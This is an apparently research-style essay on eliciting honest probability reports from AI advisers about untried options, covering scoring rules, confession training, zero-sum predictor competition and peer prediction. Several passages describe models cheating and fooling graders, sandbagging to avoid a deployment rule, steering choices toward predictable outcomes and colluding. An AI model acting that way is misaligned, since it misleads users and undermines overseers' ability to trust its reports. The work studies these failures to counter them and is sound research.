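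Part of this could come from the final answer's own error, which the score includes. Correcting that error can also improve the other probabilities, because they must all add up to 1. If a model gives its favourite 0.8 when the right figure is 0.6, correcting it frees 0.2 for the rest. The total for the rejected answers is then right, but the model may still divide it wrongly. In the workshop where exactly one of three repairs would work, the model gave B 0.3 and C 0.1 when their true chances were 0.05 and 0.35. This reward would not have corrected those figures, because the model's figure for A was accurate. Developers who have an answer key can easily fix this with a proper score that covers the whole distribution.

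### Predicting what the alternatives would do

Without an answer key, developers in some fields can get results by waiting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train language models to forecast real events and apply a proper scoring rule once the events resolve. The method needs no human labels, but it relies on the result arriving whatever the model forecasts. If the user tries A and it works, developers will never learn by waiting whether B would have worked.

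In a computer environment that can return to an earlier state, an agent can try the alternatives itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from expert demonstrations. At each step, they sample several actions that the expert did not take, carry them out, and record what happens. On a flight-booking site, for example, the model might enter an invalid date and get an error message. They then train the model to predict the recorded text from the situation and the action, which they call *implicit world modeling*, and afterwards train it to imitate the expert.

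The prediction stage applies the log score to actions the expert rejected. The developers collect the results before this training starts, so the model can't improve its prediction score by recommending a predictable action. This method comes closer to passing the test than any other that doesn't need an answer key.

Training on these predictions also helps agents do their tasks. Across eight benchmarks and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding the prediction stage always improved on imitation alone. The gains ranged from 0.9 points on a search task to 18.4 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where one model's success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. Trying more alternatives at each step generally helped more.

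Zhang and colleagues also tested DPO on the same data, treating the expert's action as the preferred response and the alternatives as the rejected ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 53.1% on WebShop with DPO, compared with 58.6% with implicit world modeling, and DPO training collapsed within tens of steps. A preference pair records only that the expert's action was better, while the prediction objective also trains the model on what each alternative led to.

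Success at a task isn't evidence that a model is honest about the options it rejects, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the predictions were calibrated. Their models predict the next state of the environment, which may not reveal whether an action eventually works. An agent might correctly predict that a website will accept a form, but not whether the booking will go through.

The prediction is also separate from the advice. During training, the model sees an action and predicts the text that follows, but a user reads a remark about B in a response that recommends A. If raters reward confident dismissals, the model could dismiss B in its advice and still predict B's result accurately when asked directly. Liang and colleagues found a similar split in their simulated shop, where RLHF changed what the assistant claimed much more than what it appeared to believe. Developers could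 reduce this risk by showing users the prediction itself, in the same format that the training scored.

Later training might also undo the improvement. Once the imitation stage begins, nothing scores predictions about the alternatives, so training the model's choice of actions could make those predictions less accurate. Keeping some prediction examples in every later stage would be a simple precaution.

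### When the objective leaves out the failures

Small changes in how developers collect the data can remove the benefit. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reproduces implicit world modeling without expert demonstrations. The model makes four attempts at each task, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring attempt and sample three actions and their results from it for the model to predict. This still trains the model to predict results, but it leaves out the other three attempts, which are the most likely to contain rejected or failed alternatives.

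That kind of selection would also make predictions about repairs too optimistic. Suppose repair B works a quarter of the time, and developers try it on four similar machines but train the model only on the best result. The chance that at least one of the four attempts succeeds is 68%, so the model will learn to report 0.68 instead of 0.25. The log score is still strictly proper, but it now rewards accurate predictions of the best result in four attempts.

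Zhang and colleagues' other method, *self-reflection*, carries a different risk. The model sees the results of the expert's action and an alternative, then explains why the expert's action is better. The developers then train it to produce that explanation followed by the expert's action. In one example, the model explains that a $30 red shirt exceeds a $20 budget, while a $15 blue shirt is within it.

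This explanation is true and useful, but the method always has the model argue for the expert's action. Zhang and colleagues note that when they sampled many alternatives, some also led to success. The model would still have had to explain why the expert's choice was better. Training on such explanations could teach a model to argue against good options it doesn't recommend, much as rewarding a persuasive case could.

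Self-reflection improved task success about as much as implicit world modeling did, and more on travel planning, where it added 12.8 to 15.0 points. A developer who compared the two methods only by task success would therefore have no reason to notice the difference. To find it, they would have to check the model's statements about alternatives that the environment shows would have worked.

### Borrowing results from similar cases

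If nobody can try B on this machine, developers might use B's success rate on similar machines as the target. Singh and colleagues did this when training a model to estimate each team's chance of winning during an American football game. Rewarding forecasts according to who won that game failed, partly because a single result is a noisy target, so they instead used the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations.

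A team with a 25% chance of winning either wins or loses, so a single result has a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 0.043 for an average over 100 similar games. Singh and colleagues also excluded the model's written reasoning, which ordinary training had corrupted, from the training updates. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model was as well calibrated as the betting market.

Football games produce results whatever anyone forecasts, so past games cover every kind of situation, but repair logs include B only where someone chose it. In the worn-seal example, B works on 70% of machines with a worn seal and 10% of the rest. If past technicians tried B only on worn seals and the log doesn't record the seal's state, the target for every machine becomes 70%. A model that honestly reports 0.10 for a machine with a sound seal then gets a penalty of 0.36, while one that reports 0.70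 gets none. If the log does record the seal's state, it still contains no trials of B on machines with sound seals, so the model has no target for them.

Past cases are more useful if people chose B for reasons unrelated to its chance of success. For example, A's part may have been out of stock for a month, or one workshop may have habitually tried B first. Developers could then compare similar machines without ordering random trials.

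Using even a good average as the training target can penalise honesty when the model knows something the records leave out. Suppose the average for machines of this type is 0.25, but the user has described a noise that makes B more promising, raising the model's estimate to 0.45. An honest report gets a penalty of 0.04, while a report of 0.25 gets none. Under a Brier score on B's actual result, reporting 0.45 would have been best. Averaging makes the target less noisy but removes the reward for information the average doesn't contain. In Singh and colleagues' study, the betting market kept a small advantage, which they attribute to live information about the game that the model's inputs lacked.

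### Learned simulators

Unlike an average, a *learned simulator* predicts the result of an action in a situation that may never have occurred. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work that uses language models as such simulators, called *world models*, which are separate from the agent. A simulator could predict B's result whenever a user tries A, and developers could then apply a proper score to the reports on both options.

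Training against any simulator would reward the adviser for matching the simulator's mistakes. A simulator fitted to the repair logs would be based on the same selected trials as the average, so it could also rate B at 0.70 on machines with sound seals. Testing the simulator on options that people usually choose would not reveal this error.

If the simulator and the adviser both learned from the same manuals, they may share mistakes about B. Their agreement would then make the adviser's report look accurate without providing new evidence. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten steps of a task right only about 60% of the time.

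A simulator built from tested physical laws, or one that developers regularly check by trying rejected options, could be much more reliable. But its reliability would come from those laws and trials, because scoring the adviser against the simulator adds no evidence about B.

### Scoring the report apart from the choice

Developers can also train the recommendation and the report with separate rewards. The cleanest version follows Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-expert scheme, with separate weights for an adviser and a predictor. The predictor forecasts the result of each repair and is scored with a proper scoring rule whenever a result is observed.

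The predictor reports after the adviser has chosen, so neither has an incentive to steer the user toward a repair because its result is easy to predict. This no longer holds if the user changes their mind after reading the forecasts, because the forecasts then affect the choice. Separating the two models also doesn't reveal B's result if the user tries only A, so the predictor has no more incentive to be honest about B than a single model had.

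A separate predictor also gives its own estimates, not the adviser's. That may be enough for a user who only wants to know whether B will work, but an overseer who wants to know whether the adviser recommended A in good faith needs the adviser's own estimate.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write both a main answer and a report on it, called a *confession*. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, says whether it followed them, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it can therefore keep the reward for its answer and also earn the reward for honesty.

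In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept and says most of the missed cases involved genuine confusion.

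Scoring the confession separately from the main answer removes the pressure from raters who like to see rejected options confidently dismissed. A model can state in its confession that rejected option B has a one-in-four chance of working without lowering the rating of its main answer. But the confession needs its own reward, and the judge who decides whether it is honest has never seen B tried.

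*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty might get more reward even when the judge doesn't know the truth. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating gives it the higher expected reward. When it is then asked to confess, it might again fool the judge half the time by denying that it cheated. But it can also point to the line of code where it cheated, which the judge can easily verify. If the judge accepts that confession more than half the time, confessing gives the model a higher expected reward than denying.

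A number for B is harder to support with evidence. If the model's written reasoning put B's chance of success at 0.25 but its answer said B would almost certainly fail, a judge who can read both will see the conflict. That conflict supports the confession, as in the programming case. If the estimate isn't in the text, the judge can't tell an honest 0.25 from a false 0.05, and a judge who thinks B is hopeless may give the false report a higher score.

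A result from Barak and colleagues suggests that models may disclose their reasons less readily than their actions. Their confession training improved most evaluations but appeared to make confessions worse on tests for *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly). In most of the apparent failures, the confession disclosed the wrong answers but not the motive, which was to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well. These cases were borderline, and they concern motives rather than probabilities. But a confession about B would also have to reveal something the judge may not be able to see in the answer.

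Barak and colleagues also warn that a model's confessions might be honest about what developers ask, but not about what they didn't think to ask. A developer concerned about rejected options should therefore require the report to give a probability for each one, not just ask whether the answer broke any rules.

### What shared weights can undo

When one network produces both the recommendation and the report, keeping two scores is not enough to separate the incentives. If training adjusts the whole response using the sum of the scores, the network has a single combined reward. If accuracy has too much weight in that sum, recommending an option that will predictably fail can again earn the highest reward.

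Ma and colleagues separate their two rewards with *gradient masks*, which stop each reward from adjusting the tokens that the other one trains. OpenAI likewise applies the honesty reward only to the confession. With the rewards separated, training updates no longer reward a choice for making the later report easier. A developer who trained several models and kept the one with the highest combined score would restore that incentive.

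Masks don't prevent side effects, because training the main answer and training the report change the same parameters. Training the model to dismiss B persuasively in its main answer could make its report more dismissive too, and training the report could change the recommendation. These effects can happen even if neither reward favours them, so a proof about the two rewards can't rule them out.

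OpenAI's experiments provide some evidence that these side effects need not dominate. The researchers deliberately trained a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. When a task required sentences of particular lengths, the model learned to write the required word count after each sentence, even when the count was wrong. The judge became worse at detecting failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. The same weights produced the answers and the confessions, and the same weak judge graded both. But the judge could check an admitted failure by looking at a particular sentence, and it can't check B's chance of success that way.

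Sharing weights also has an advantage. Barak and colleagues note that a model writing a confession can draw on the internal computations behind its answer, including ones it never put into words. A separate predictor would have to work from the text. They have not yet measured how much this access improves confessions, and suggest doing so by comparing a model's reports on its own answers with its reports on another model's.

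### Options nobody can list

Even with an answer key, developers can't score every option when there are too many to list. A program can have countless possible fixes, and a user might think of one that the model never considered. The formula that made every report count assumed a fixed list of options, which many real decisions don't have.

"None of the above" is a partial solution. It lets a model assign probability to its list being incomplete, but it gives the user no information about any particular option the model left out. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, removing it raised calibration error on open-ended questions from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1. The models also tended to give it more probability when they were less confident in their final answer.

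Listing alternatives can also interfere with solving the problem. On the maths problems in OlympiadBench, asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution over answers instead of a single answer with a confidence lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning in mathematics leads to one result and leaves few plausible alternatives. After reward training, accuracy with the distribution was 74.0%, so the model could learn to list alternatives and still solve the problems.

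For honesty about rejected options, the list only needs to include options that could matter to the user, such as those the model mentions and those the user asks about. If only the options in the model's answer count, the model can avoid being scored on an option by not mentioning it. Requiring a fixed number of answers makes this harder, because the Multi-Answer RLCR reward favours the most likely answers. Developers can also add options from users, experts or other models before the model responds.

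If the resulting list is long, an answer key lets trainers score a random sample. With 40 possible fixes for a program, they could test four chosen at random and multiply the total penalty by ten. As with the weighted random trials, the expected penalty stays the same, but no user has to accept a worse fix because the tests run on a copy of the program. The owner of the broken machine has only one attempt, so even if the list contains only A and B, trying A leaves B without a result.

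## Can other predictors stand in for outcomes that never happen?

When the user tries one option, nobody learns whether another would have worked, but a second predictor may have its own estimate for the untried option. Hudson makes predictors compete on accuracy, so that one can score higher by correcting another's false prediction. Wang and Pfeiffer score each predictor against evidence that someone else holds about the untried option.

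### Paying for relative accuracy

In Hudson's mechanism, two or more predictors each report a chance of success for every option. The decision maker believes the most favourable report on each option and chooses the option with the highest chance of success. Once the result is known, each predictor receives its accuracy score for the chosen option minus the average score of the others. The accuracy score can be any symmetric, strictly proper score, such as the Brier score. These rewards always add up to zero.

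A single predictor gained by steering the user from A to B because B's result was easier to predict. With two predictors, the switch makes forecasting easier for both by the same amount, so the gain cancels out.

Suppose both predictors believe that A has a 0.5 chance of working and B has a 0.25 chance. The table shows how much Brier score Predictor 2 can expect to gain at Predictor 1's expense.

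| Predictor 1 reports (A, B) | Predictor 2 reports (A, B) | Repair tried | Predictor 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | A | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | A | 0.09 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | B | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | B | 0.1225 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6 | B | 0 |

If only Predictor 1 understates A, the user believes Predictor 2's report of 0.5 and still tries A. Predictor 1's expected penalty is 0.34 and Predictor 2's is 0.25, so Predictor 2 gains 0.09. If both understate A, the user tries B and they tie, but either could then gain 0.09 by reporting 0.5. The shared lie is therefore not an *equilibrium*, which is a set of reports where no predictor can do better by changing only its own. Jointly overstating B is not an equilibrium either, for the same reason.

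This depends on the user believing the more favourable report. If the user believed the less favourable one, Predictor 2 could not get A tried by correcting its report, and the shared understatement would remain. Averaging the reports also works with two predictors, under a standard assumption about the user's preferences. With three or more, one predictor may be unable to outweigh the others.

The published version of Hudson's paper gives a medical example. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. A single predictor gets its best score by falsely predicting that extra care would raise the death rate above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care, and the resulting deaths are easy to forecast. If the false figure were 95%, a competitor that reported the true 20% would get the patients treated and gain 0.56 in Brier score.

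### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson assumes that every predictor knows the true chances. It is then an equilibrium for all of them to report honestly, and in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option and every predictor describes that option honestly. He also proves that a symmetric score can achieve this only if it is zero-sum, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

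The joint score is only quasi-strictly proper, so predictors gain nothing by misreporting the other options but don't generally lose by it either. Their numbers can only be so false, however. If Predictor 1's report on B is bad enough, Predictor 2 can report that B has slightly more than a 0.5 chance. The user then tries B, and Predictor 2 wins because its number, though too high, is closer to the truth.

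Under the Brier score, this is worthwhile only if Predictor 1's report on B is off by more than 0.25. Any report from 0 to 0.5 is therefore safe, which is about the same range a single predictor already had. For a third repair, C, with a 0.4 chance, a competitor has to overstate by only 0.1 to get it tried, so reports on C must stay between 0.3 and 0.5. The limit is tight for options that are nearly as good as the best one and may not restrict reports on poor ones at all. It also doesn't guarantee the right ranking, since both predictors could report 0.45 for B and 0.35 for C, and a user without the part for A would then try B, the worse repair.

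Hudson notes that this limit depends on the choice of score. The log score penalizes reports near zero more heavily, so the report on B can't fall below about 0.08. That rules out a report of 0.05 but not 0.10, and a user who believes 0.10 will still scrap a machine that was worth a $150 attempt.

Occasional random choice makes honesty strictly best for more options. With a single predictor, this generally requires giving every option some chance, including harmful ones. With two predictors, the decision maker can use the reports to exclude some options. Suppose the user tries A most of the time but gives a 5% chance to any other repair that at least one predictor rates at 0.15 or higher. If both predictors report 0.05 for B, the user never tries it. But either predictor can make the user try B sometimes by reporting 0.25, and will gain an average of 0.04 each time the user does. Hudson proves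 that, under mild conditions on the decision rule, the decision maker excludes only options they would exclude if they knew the truth. Predictors still have no strict incentive to give honest numbers for the excluded options.

### Trying the options that predictors disagree about

Hudson also describes a rule that makes honesty strictly best for every option without random choice. The decision maker takes an option the predictors disagree about if there is one, and otherwise takes the best option.

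Suppose both predictors report 0.05 for B. If one switches to 0.25, the user tries B because the predictors disagree, and the honest predictor gains 0.04. A predictor can gain in the same way whenever both report the same false number for any repair, so the only equilibrium is complete honesty. The predictors then agree about everything, and the user always tries A. The user never has to observe B's result, because the possibility of a trial is enough to keep the predictors honest about it.

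The proof depends on every predictor knowing the exact truth. If two predictors honestly report 0.25 and 0.26 for B, the user has to try B. Realistic predictors would nearly always disagree slightly, and Hudson says the choice would then have no relation to what the user wants. The rule could even require a disastrous action because the predictors disagreed slightly about how disastrous it would be. If the user instead believes the more favourable report, small errors usually still lead to a nearly optimal choice.

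Asking for a report on every option is also impractical when there are thousands. Hudson shows that the decision maker can instead split the list in half, ask what would happen if they continued with each half, and keep the better half, repeating until one option remains. A list of 1,000 options then takes about ten comparisons. This finds the best option, but most of the rejected options never get individual reports.

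### Experiments in a toy environment

Hudson tested the zero-sum score in a small simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions that looked better. Hudson trained the predictors with a log score and deliberately let the training account for how each prediction changed the choice, which gave them a direct incentive to steer it.

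He compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. In the other, he used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to get two slightly different predictions from the same model.

Under ordinary training, the model became the most accurate about the chosen action because it steered the decision maker to predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

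A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the steering incentive from training, which makes sense because the two methods produce nearly identical updates. The dropout version reduced steering faster and further than removing the incentive did, but its advantage over the identical copy was not statistically significant.

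Every action in the main experiments had some chance of being taken, so the experiments don't test reports on actions that nobody ever takes. Hudson also ran a version that excluded actions rated below the median and found no major change. But an action excluded in one situation was probably allowed in others, where the model could still learn about it, whereas B might never be tried in any situation.

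### A second opinion on missing detail

A single forecaster could mislead a firm choosing between old and new software by reporting only the total chances of success and failure. Hudson and colleagues show that a second agent can prevent this. The first agent chooses how finely to describe the outcomes, and the second can split the description further. Both are rewarded for simplicity, but if the finer description changes the decision, the second agent receives a bonus larger than any possible reward for simplicity, and the bonus is deducted from the first agent's reward.

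In the software example, the second agent would split failure into minor and major. The old software then looks better than the new (7.9 versus about 7.4), so the firm keeps the old software and the second agent collects the bonus. To avoid this loss, the first agent has to provide the distinction from the start.

Hudson and colleagues tried the idea on language models, which had to propose tests that would help a judge choose between two pieces of code. When asked only for tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly 14 on average. Insisting on brevity reduced this to just under 2, but the judge then chose less accurately. Prompts that explained the mechanism and told the model to maximise its score led to fewer tests and better choices than the ordinary prompts. When they trained eight open models on the reward, six proposed fewer tests, mostly with little change in the judge's accuracy. These results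 show whether a model supplies relevant information, but not whether its probabilities for rejected options are honest.

### Oesterheld's objections

When Hudson first presented the zero-sum idea, Caspar Oesterheld questioned what it added to the decision scoring rules he had studied with Conitzer. Those rules, which pay an expert in shares of the result, already remove any gain from lying about untaken options. He added that in their two-expert scheme, where one predictor recommends and another forecasts, the decision maker would get a good recommendation and an honest forecast even if the predictors had different beliefs, a case Hudson's theorem doesn't cover.

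Hudson replied that such rules require somebody to write down the decision maker's utility function, which is often very difficult. His paper adds that the rules can fail if an outcome changes what the decision maker values or can honestly report. Under the zero-sum score, people only have to compare the forecasts and choose.

Oesterheld answered that under his rules the decision maker need only rate the actual result, after it occurs. Comparing forecasts could be harder, because a forecast for a complicated decision covers a huge number of possible outcomes. He also worried that predictors would search for options whose forecasts merely look good to people. Hudson thought it safer for people to choose using the forecasts than to have a formula effectively choose for them, since the formula might leave out something important.

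Hudson's reply is weak for repairs, where the outcomes are easy to rank. Oesterheld himself identified one clear advantage of the zero-sum score, though he considered it minor. The score works for people who don't decide by average results, such as a user who refuses any repair with more than a 1% chance of starting a fire.

He also pointed out that predictors have little reason to study an option they are confident nobody will choose. A predictor could therefore honestly report a belief about B that it had put no effort into forming.

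### Predicting someone else's evidence

Wang and Pfeiffer's proxy mechanisms score the report on B directly. In the bench-test version, the decision maker had her own evidence about B, and the predictors forecast what it would show. Two variants cover a decision maker who has none.

In one variant, the decision-maker pays an expert adviser a share of her reward. For example, a mechanic might listen to the machine and judge whether repair B looks promising. The mechanic profits when she chooses well, so it is in the mechanic's interest to report that judgement honestly. The other predictors forecast the judgement before hearing it, and she scores their forecasts against it whichever repair she tries.

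The other variant needs no results. Two experts report their evidence and earn a reward for agreeing, a method known as *peer prediction*. They could guarantee agreement by always calling B promising, so the reward has to subtract the agreement expected by chance, estimated from earlier tasks. Suppose half of all repairs work and each expert's evidence is right two times in three. Honest experts agree 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and earn 0.056 on average. Experts who always say "promising" agree every time, but their expected agreement by chance is also 100%, so they earn nothing. The remaining predictors then forecast one expert's evidence.

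All three versions assume that the evidence is related to the real result and that each person's errors are independent of everyone else's. The adviser or the paired experts must also stay out of the forecasting and not collude with the forecasters. Wang and Pfeiffer simulated only the version in which the decision maker has her own evidence. With three simple learning programs and two options, the forecasting error took about 5 million rounds to level off.

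### Collusion

Under the zero-sum score, predictors can't all gain by telling the same lie, because their scores add up to zero. If two predictors agree to understate A, each has an expected score of zero, and either can gain 0.09 by breaking the agreement.

Proxy scores lack this protection. Suppose the mechanic secretly agrees to always call B promising, and the predictors forecast this with certainty. Their Brier penalty falls to zero, compared with about 0.24 if they believe B has a 0.25 chance and forecast honestly. The mechanic's share of the reward discourages this only if the false judgement leads to worse choices and the predictors don't pay the mechanic enough to make up for it. Wang and Pfeiffer say the decision maker must prevent collusion, but they don't explain how.

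Neither approach is designed for predictors that have a stake in which option is chosen. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes study experts with an outside interest in a decision, such as a climate scientist whose property would lose value if a city built flood barriers. They prove that if the decision depends on the experts' beliefs at all, no payment scheme with a limited budget can always prevent distortion. The worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the experts' outside interests divided by the budget. In their flood example, consulting more experts reduces the distortion. The experts forecast an event that everyone will eventually observe, such as a hurricane, so their accuracy can be scored whatever the city decides. By contrast, two mechanics who both earn commission on the part for B could understate A together, and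 if the commission were larger than the reward for disagreeing with the other, A would never be tried.

### Copies of one model

Developers could use two copies of the same model as the predictors, so that both have the same information. Hudson and colleagues did this in their experiments. They argue that a model without memory can play both parts with no incentive to collude.

But the honesty proof assumes that each predictor treats the other's report as fixed. A model might instead reason that its copy will give the same report it does. It would then expect a score of zero for any report, true or false, so the competition would give it no incentive to be honest.

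Copies also share mistakes. If both wrongly believe that repair A has a 0.2 chance of working, the user tries B every time, the copies tie, and nothing reveals the error. Both reports are honest because they match what the copies believe, but the user keeps choosing the worse repair.

Peer prediction can reward shared mistakes. Suppose two copies of a model call B promising on one brand of machine and unpromising on another, although the brand makes no difference. The copies agree every time. If each brand accounts for half the machines, they would agree half the time by chance, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is nine times what honest experts with independent evidence earned in the earlier example. The copies' agreement would also look like strong confirmation to the user.

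### Predictors that know different things

Two models with different training would be less likely to share mistakes, but they would know different things, which violates the main assumption of Hudson's theorem. Suppose both predictors know that A has a 0.5 chance, but only Predictor 1 knows that C has a 0.4 chance. Predictor 2 believes C's chance is 0.1. If both are honest, the user tries A and the predictors tie. If Predictor 1 reports 0.51 for C, the user tries C, and Predictor 1 gains about 0.08 because 0.51 is still much closer to 0.4 than 0.1 is. The user's expected cost rises by $100, and Predictor 1's report is false even for the option taken.

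The dropout experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the zero-sum score still reduced steering even though the two predictions differed. But both predictions came from one network with the same training, so neither had a lasting advantage on any particular option. Hudson lists a theorem for predictors with different information as future work.

Believing the more favourable report also leads to overestimates when honest predictors make independent errors. If each report is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the higher of two reports is 0.05 too high on average. Larger errors increase this bias, so the user will tend to favour the options that the predictors predict least accurately.
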